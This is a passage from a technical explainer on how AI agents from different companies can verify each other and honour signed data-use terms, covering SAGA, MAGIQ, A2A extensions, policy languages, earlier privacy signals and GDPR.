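The contact policy is the obstacle to a first order. If no rule matches A, the Provider refuses the contact and B never sees the envelope. B could add a broad rule with a small budget, but it would then be accepting strangers again and relying mainly on the Provider's identity check. That check identifies a person with an email address, and having an address at a.example doesn't show that the person may commit A's money.

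### MAGIQ counts messages on both sides

SAGA enforces only the receiver's policy. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Provider but lets both users set limits. Each user can list which agents their agent may contact or answer, and can cap the number of sessions and the messages and time in each session. If one user allows 20 messages and the other allows 12, the session ends after 12. The shorter time limit also applies if both agents are honest, but if one is corrupt, only the honest agent's time limit is certain to hold.

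The message limit uses a hash chain. A hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. For three messages, A's agent starts from a secret value `s0` and computes:

```
s1 = H(s0)
s2 = H(s1)
s3 = H(s2)
```

Software controlled by A's user signs `s3` and the number 3. A's agent includes `s2` in its first message, and B checks that `H(s2)` equals `s3`. The next two messages reveal `s1` and `s0`, and then A's agent has no values left to reveal. The full protocol also includes the session and the receiving agent in each hash, so A's agent can't reuse the chain in another session or with another agent.

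An agent that coordinates several others can divide a total among them, with one signature for all the chains. This has the same drawback as splitting the euro budget in advance. The total also doesn't follow the work down the chain, because B's messages to C belong to a separate session with B's own limits.

MAGIQ's cryptography is meant to resist quantum computers. SAGA uses kinds of public-key algorithm that draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST would deprecate by 2030 and retire by 2035.

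| | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a user, on the user's side (once) | 2.34 ms | 36.2 s |
| Provider's work for each new session | 1.46 ms | 2.96 ms |
| Sender's cryptographic work per message | 1.44 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Data to set up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
| Time added to a two-agent task | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |

The main practical drawback is that agents exchange about 42 times as much data to open a session as they do in SAGA. The differences in computing time are smaller and less informative, because the researchers appear to have reused SAGA's timings instead of running both systems on one machine. The timings match those in the original SAGA paper to the hundredth of a millisecond. The two papers also share two authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

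Avizheh and colleagues prove that the protocol enforces its limits, provided the cryptography is sound, the clocks agree and the Provider follows the rules. But these limits on messages don't cap spending, since a single message can book a €2,000 delivery. So A would still have to send its envelope inside the session, and B's software would have to apply it.

### What the provider learns and can block

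Neither design sends the agents' conversation through the Provider, so the Provider doesn't see A's €2,000 ceiling or the customer's address. It does see users' email addresses, where their agents run, whom each agent accepts, and when one agent asks to contact another. It could work out much of B's customer list from this. Both designs assume that the Provider may be curious but follows the protocol, and MAGIQ's proof doesn't cover what the Provider learns.

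An honest Provider can refuse unwanted contacts and deactivate an agent when its owner asks. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a compromised Provider could shut users out, admit people without checking their identity and expose private data. It could also ignore a request to revoke an agent, let forbidden contacts through and block permitted ones. If B relied on the Provider to identify A, B could not trust that identification once the Provider admitted unchecked users.

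They tested several defences for SAGA:

| Defence | How it works | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Several copies of the Provider must agree on every operation | About 1% of SAGA's throughput for the most common requests |
| Monitoring | The operator checks network, host and database logs for misconduct | About 95% |
| Auditing | Test agents run by users send requests and check the answers | About 85% |
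| Hybrid | Only selected users and agents get full replication | As little as twice SAGA's latency |

Monitoring and auditing add far less overhead, but they detect misconduct rather than prevent it. B might learn only after the truck had left that the Provider had admitted an impostor. Laws and colleagues therefore suggest full replication for the most privileged agents and lighter protection for the rest.

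SAGA's design relies on an outside certificate authority to certify users' keys, but its prototype runs that authority as part of the Provider. A real deployment should separate the two, because whoever controlled both could certify a false key in A's name.

Syros and colleagues say that nobody has yet designed a protocol between providers, so cross-company use has the more basic difficulty that A and B have to choose the same provider. This could work in a port or an industry association where most firms already belong to one body, but it's less realistic for a retailer and a freight company that meet for the first time on the open web.

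### B's first order from A

| Approach | What B learns about the key | Does it show who may speak for A? | What B needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | The signer's domain, if B restricts where keys come from | No | A's real domain, and a card from A |
| Client ID Metadata Document | Its holder controls a web domain | No | A's real domain |
| Agent Badge | A named issuer published the agent | Only that the issuer stands behind the agent | Reason to trust the issuer |
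| Credential presentation | It belongs to the credential's subject, if the credential names it | Yes, if the credential states it | A list of trusted issuers |
| SAGA | It belongs to a verified user's agent | No | A shared provider and a matching contact rule |
| MAGIQ | It belongs to a verified user's agent | Only for message and time limits | A shared provider and permission on both sides |

B needs stronger evidence of who set some terms than others. It can accept a restriction from a stranger if the restriction covers only data sent with it. For example, if an impostor sends B an address and asks B to delete it within 24 hours, B loses nothing by agreeing. B needs stronger evidence for a promise to pay, because B bears the loss if A never made the promise.

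For the €420 booking, the most practical combination is a client document and a credential. B finds A's domain in a source it already trusts, such as a business register, and checks that the client document on that domain contains the envelope's key. B then asks for a credential that authorises the order desk to spend. If A pays before the truck leaves, B doesn't need to judge A's credit.

C's decision is easier. It bills B, so it needs to know who A is mainly for the rules on the customer's address, and it can accept those rules as restrictions.

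After the first order, B should store A's domain as well as its key. If someone steals the key, A can publish a new one at the same address, and B can verify the next envelope without having to establish A's identity again.

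## Getting another vendor's agent to honour the terms

B can identify A, verify the envelope and check every step its own agent takes, but B still has to read the customer's address to deliver the parcel. After that, no envelope can stop B from selling the address or keeping it for years.

The Governed Object draft requires receivers to respect the purpose and the expiry, but a receiver that breaks the rules can ignore both. Chapman calls this a deliberate limitation and argues that the signed terms still serve as evidence, which "converts an undetectable breach into an attributable one."

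Some breaches will be unintentional, because B may have no system that can tie data to a purpose. An industry study that Uchibeke cites put adoption of this capability, called purpose binding, at only 37% across all industries, and found that 90% of government organisations lack it for AI agents.

### What a signed record proves after a breach

Suppose that three weeks after the delivery, the customer receives advertising from an insurer that bought the address from a data broker. To hold B responsible, A has to show four things:

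1. Someone misused the address.
2. The misused copy came from B.
3. B received A's terms.
4. B accepted them.

A's signature proves none of these.

A signed record doesn't reveal misuse, so Chapman's claim holds only for breaches that A discovers some other way. The insurer's letter exposes this breach, but if B had instead used the address to train a pricing model, neither A nor the customer would have noticed.

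Tracing the copy to B is also hard, because A, C, the haulier and every other shop the customer uses have the customer's address too. A can test B by sending parcels to its own staff under a spelling that it gives to no other company. Advertising under that spelling would point to B or to a company that got the data from B. Firms that rent out mailing lists have long planted names this way. But the test only samples B's conduct, and it can't show what happened to this customer's address.

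Receipt and acceptance need B's signature. A can sign an envelope at any time and give it an earlier date, so B could claim that A wrote the 24-hour rule after the dispute began. The draft doesn't require a signed acceptance, but B could send one like this:

```
{
  "accepts": "env-0093",
  "envelopeHash": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "issuer": "b.example",
  "recipient": "a.example",
  "task": "task-8841",
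  "acceptedAt": "2026-10-07T10:01:00Z",
  "exceptions": [],
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The format is invented. The hash ties B's acceptance to A's exact terms. A can hold back the address until B signs. In that case, B's agent pauses the task for missing input while A's software checks the acceptance.

### When two vendors read "delivery booking" differently

B can sign the terms and still interpret them differently from A. For example, before B takes a parcel, it might send the recipient's address to a fraud-screening company, which keeps the address to assess other retailers' orders. B considers this an ordinary part of booking a delivery, but A considers it a new use of the customer's data. Both companies' software records the purpose as "delivery-booking", so every check succeeds despite the disagreement.

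A fixed registry would give each purpose one public definition. In Chapman's proposed registry, each value has a description, a link to a data schema and a named party who controls changes. Experts review provisional entries, and someone must revise, promote or retire each one within 24 months. A definition can also exclude actions. One of the first entries, `action:confirm`, covers a party's confirmation before a payment and forbids software from taking the money at that point. An entry for `delivery:booking` could rule out fraud screening in the same way, but reviewers can't foresee every use a freight company will invent.

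A formal policy language can express the rule in more detail. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a web standard from 2018, has permissions, prohibitions and duties, so A could permit B to use the address for one purpose and add a duty to delete it. However, *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) points out that ODRL specifies no enforcement model for duties and no way to manage them over time.

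Their own system, AgenticRei, is a prototype built on deontic logic, the logic of what an agent may and must do. It has four kinds of rule, which could cover the delivery as follows:

- **Permission:** B's agent may read the address to book a delivery.
- **Prohibition:** B's agent may not disclose the address for marketing.
- **Obligation:** B must delete the address by 10:00 tomorrow. This duty arises because B used the permission.
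- **Dispensation:** C need not delete the copy in a customs declaration that the law requires it to keep.

Before an agent calls a tool or messages another agent, AgenticRei's code reduces the request to a subject, an action and a resource. A logic engine outside the language model then permits or denies the request and returns any obligations. If no rule applies or the engine fails, AgenticRei blocks the action. Another component records each obligation's deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. But the agent receives the obligation as text, so a language model may still have to carry it out. For deletion, B should use an ordinary scheduled job. Joshi and colleagues measured decision times of under 10 milliseconds on a single machine. Their prototype only simulates credential checks, and they are still connecting it to A2A.

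The engine can also reason about categories using an ontology, a formal map of which things are types of other things. If the ontology lists a children's cancer record as a type of health record, a ban on reading health records covers it automatically. For the delivery, the ontology would have to specify whether fraud screening is a type of delivery booking. If B's ontology classifies it that way and A's doesn't, the same rule gives opposite answers. A could put a hash of its ontology in the envelope so that B's software would detect the difference before A sent the address, but people would still have to resolve it.

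Schemas for individual extensions address a simpler problem. *Extension Manifest Convention*, an experimental proposal, would have every extension publish a `manifest.json` file under its own URI. A general validator could read the URI on B's Agent Card, fetch the file and check that the parameters B declares have the right fields and types. The check covers only structure, so a card could pass even if it required clients to accept some terms but gave no address for sending the acceptance. Under the convention, separate software for each protocol would have to catch such errors. The convention hasn't yet been submitted to the A2A project, which hasn't adopted it.

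| Approach | What A and B share | What it does about fraud screening |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | A written definition of each purpose | Settles the question if the definition mentions it |
| Policy language | Rules and a map of categories | Settles the question if both use the same map |
| Extension schema | Field names and types | Nothing, because both readings fit the schema |

For the delivery, the best place to start is a short registry whose entries list what they include and exclude. The freight industry would probably have to write it. The Agentic AI Foundation wants rules for specialised fields to stay in extensions, because adding them all to A2A's core would make the protocol harder to implement and slower to change.

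### When A's and B's policies conflict

Suppose B keeps delivery addresses for 90 days in case a customer reports a lost parcel, and A's envelope requires deletion within 24 hours. When two permissions differ, software can apply the narrower one, but B can't both keep an address for 90 days and delete it within 24 hours.

AgenticRei uses meta-policies to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict. In one example, a company has a rule that bans all exports of regulated data and another that lets an agent export it with a credential from the company's compliance authority. A meta-policy gives the permission priority. This works because one organisation controls both rules. A and B could each write a meta-policy that puts its own rule first, 24 hours for A and 90 days for B, but neither company has authority over the other.

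ODRL lets a policy's author choose whether permissions or prohibitions take precedence when they conflict. If the author doesn't choose, a conflict makes the whole policy void. This default is safe only if B's software then refuses the task. If the software treated a void policy as no policy, the conflict would remove all of A's limits.

Under Chapman's draft, only a legal duty to keep data overrides the sender's expiry. B's 90-day rule is a business choice, so B would have to follow A's deadline or refuse the object. But the draft doesn't require B to compare the deadline with its own retention rules before accepting, and it has no field for a counter-offer.

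The `exceptions` list in the sample acceptance could serve as one. B would enter 5 January 2027 as the earliest date it can delete the address, and A would decide whether to proceed. Without such an exchange, the conflict may go unnoticed while both agents report success. Companies have long had this problem with paper forms, when a buyer's order and a seller's confirmation contain different standard terms. Legal systems differ on which terms then apply.

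### What happened to earlier privacy signals

In 2003, Marco Casassa Mont, Siani Pearson and Pete Bramhall of Hewlett-Packard described one design for "sticky policies", which are policies attached to data. In their design, A would encrypt the address together with its policy, and B would have to ask a trusted third party for the key. The third party would release the key only after B committed to the policy, and would record the disclosure. This supplies the proof of acceptance that a Governed Object lacks. But B can still copy the address after decrypting it, and every company has to trust the third party and run compatible software. Sticky policies have had little use outside research.

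Browser signals reached far more people. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a web standard from 2002, let websites describe their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. Internet Explorer 6 gave websites a reason to use it by blocking many cookies from third-party sites that lacked an acceptable short policy. Many sites therefore added one, but the browser couldn't check whether it was true. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found errors in the short policies of 11,176 out of 33,139 websites. Thousands used the same invalid policy, which others had recommended to get around the blocking. Google's policy contained the words "This is not a P3P policy", and the browser still accepted its cookies.

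P3P had a category for delivery companies. Shops could use it to tell shoppers that the company delivering their parcel might also use their data for other purposes, or that the shop didn't know how the company used their data.

Do Not Track worked in the other direction, like A's envelope. The browser sent a `DNT: 1` header asking websites not to track the user. Most websites had no legal duty to respond, and advertisers and privacy groups couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that it no longer reflected the user's choice. The standards group closed in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the signal. In a 2023 case against LinkedIn, a Berlin court found that the signal could be a valid objection under European data protection law.

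Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is also a one-line header, but California's privacy rules require businesses to treat it as a request not to sell or share the user's data. In August 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case based partly on its failure to act on the signal.

A policy envelope currently resembles Do Not Track, since B usually loses nothing by ignoring it. A has some leverage because it can take its order elsewhere, but P3P shows the danger of using that leverage carelessly. If A favours every server that echoes the extension's URI, operators will set their servers to echo it whether or not those servers apply the terms.

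### How an extension becomes official

A policy extension would probably reach more vendors with the A2A project's backing. Anyone can publish an extension independently, but A2A's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* sets out a process for those that the project hosts:

1. **Proposal.** The author opens an issue that describes the extension, includes a first technical draft and explains why the core protocol can't do the job.
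2. **Sponsorship.** One of A2A's maintainers agrees to oversee the work and creates a repository for it, with a name that begins `experimental-ext-`.
3. **Experimental stage.** Contributors develop the specification and software. Early users have to expect breaking changes.
4. **Vote.** The extension needs a production-quality implementation, documentation, evidence of interest and committed maintainers. The Technical Steering Committee then votes, with at least half of its voting members present. A majority of those present is enough.

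The committee recommends official extensions and gives them an address on A2A's website, but nobody has to use them. A2A's software kits may leave them out, and must keep them switched off by default if they include them. B could therefore ignore an official policy extension and still conform fully to A2A. The committee can later vote to move an extension into the core protocol, and A couldn't require B to understand its terms without a change of that kind.

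No policy extension appears to have become official. In March 2026, A2A's GitHub page listed ten repositories, none with an extension prefix. On 14 May, A2A Project created a repository for the experimental OID4VP authorization extension, but that extension doesn't carry terms for data use. According to Uchibeke, the Secure Passport extension, one of the project's published examples, shares a user's preferences and session data so that agents can personalise their service, although it sounds closer to a policy envelope.

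### Had nobody proposed a governance extension?

Kang and Diponegoro (2026) claim in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* that, as of June 2026, nobody had proposed a governance extension for A2A. They use "governance" to mean collective decision-making by a community of agents. In their example, five agents decide whether a system design meets compliance rules. The agents challenge one another's claims and vote in secret. Any dissent is recorded, and the decision goes to a person if confidence is low.

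They derive six requirements from this idea and score five protocols against them, with two points for full support and one for partial support. A2A gets one point out of 12. The Open Agent Passport, which checks an agent's actions before they run, covers parts of two requirements that A2A lacks.

| Requirement | Kang and Diponegoro's rating of A2A | What the Open Agent Passport would add |
|---|---|---|
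| Membership: admitting and removing agents | Partial | Nothing |
| Deliberation: structured argument | Absent | Nothing |
| Voting | Absent | Nothing |
| Dissent: a record of minority views | Absent | Nothing |
| Human escalation | Absent | A rule that sends an action to a person |
| Audit: a tamper-evident record for replaying decisions | Absent | A signed record of each decision |

Uchibeke reported in March 2026 that someone had already proposed the passport as an A2A extension, in the project's discussion 1404. Kang and Diponegoro give credit for partial support, so this proposal contradicts their claim even under their own definition. They may still be right that nobody had proposed an extension for voting or dissent.

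There are more counterexamples if governance means limits on a single request. By June 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, had an extension that connects an agent to a "guardian agent" to secure its incoming and outgoing messages. In September 2025, Stephens and colleagues described the policy gates at Identity Machines. APOA, an independent software package, puts tokens that grant limited authority in A2A messages. The web guide *A2A Protocol — Agent-to-Agent*, a secondary source, lists issue 1575, an open proposal for an Agent Passport System with scoped delegation and signed receipts.

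Kang and Diponegoro may have missed some of this work because they date A2A's extension mechanism to version 1.0.1, in May 2026. Google had announced the mechanism eight months earlier.

### Five ways to secure compliance

With no official extension to rely on, A has to give B other reasons to comply, or limit what B can do.

| Means | How it protects the address | Does it still work if B is dishonest? | What A needs first |
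|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | B pays if it breaks the terms | Only if A discovers the breach | An agreement with B |
| Receipts and audit | B leaves evidence that others can check | Partly, if an outsider inspects B's systems | Access to B's records |
| Remote attestation | A sends the address only to software it has checked | Yes, until the address leaves that software | Suitable hardware and code that A can review |
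| Withholding data | B never gets the full address | Yes | Another way to deliver the parcel |
| Law | A regulator can fine B | Only if someone discovers the breach | A law that covers B |

A and B can sign a contract in advance that binds B to any envelope whose acceptance is signed with B's key. The contract can define "delivery booking", rank the envelope above B's standard terms and give A the right to an audit. It should also set a sum for B to pay for each breach, since A would struggle to prove its loss from one leaked address. This works well for regular partners but is slow for a first order. An industry body could publish standard terms for the envelope to link to, much as Gomes Marques links reuse rights to a full licence.

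**Receipts and audit.** *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a certificate for each important action that records who authorised it, what the agent assumed, who approved it and what happened. Recording assumptions would help with fraud screening, because B would have to note at the time that it counted screening as part of the booking. The certificate also classifies how much control an approval had over the action. For A's €600 booking, `pre_execution_gate` means the system could hold the booking until a person approved it, while `observe_only` means the evidence arrived afterwards, so the booking may have gone ahead without waiting for approval.

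Wang tested the method on 96 recorded action sequences, expanded from 24 cases, in four kinds of agent software. When Wang removed the component that protects the evidence, the system still sent actions to the right checks, but its proofs became unstable. The benchmark isn't public, and the test didn't cover an operator who lies. Pidlisnyi (2026), in *Agent Passport System (APS)*, proposes a common format for signed receipts, which would help A read receipts from several vendors. But a deletion receipt is still only B's claim that it deleted the data, so an auditor who can search B's databases and backups provides better evidence.

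**Remote attestation.** B runs its booking software in an isolated part of a processor. The hardware hashes the software and signs the hash, which A compares with the hash of a version it has reviewed. If they match, A encrypts the address with a key that only this software can use. Uchibeke describes Proof-of-Guardrail, a system that uses this technique to prove that a safety check ran. Attestation can show that B's software deletes its copy on time, but it doesn't protect the address once it is on a parcel label or a driver's phone. Every software update changes the hash, so someone has to review each new version.

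**Withholding data.** A could send the street address directly to the haulier that makes the final delivery, or let the customer collect the parcel from a locker, so that B never receives the address and can't misuse it. This goes further than delaying disclosure until B accepts the terms, and is the strongest protection of the five. However, it may cost more, and C may still need the recipient's full details for customs.

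The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the address whether or not A sends an envelope. As Chapman notes, Article 5 limits the use of personal data to specified purposes and compatible ones, and limits storage to the time necessary. Chapman claims that a Governed Object puts the purpose and the deadline where software can act on them, but not that it amounts to compliance.

The envelope's legal role depends on the role B plays. If B handles the address purely on A's behalf, it may do so only on A's documented instructions, and a signed envelope is a convenient way to document them. If B decides for itself how and why to use the address, it has its own duties under the regulation. B could then defend its fraud screening, because under the regulation's preamble, processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud is a legitimate interest. A regulator or court would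 weigh that interest against the customer's interests. The most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR sets no 24-hour limit, and B could argue that it needs the address for 90 days to handle claims. A's shorter deadline therefore depends on B's acceptance of the envelope or on a contract. The GDPR also doesn't cover A's spending limits, but A can enforce those more easily because it controls the money. If B books a €2,400 shipment after accepting a €2,000 ceiling, A can refuse to pay the difference and cite B's signed acceptance in its defence.
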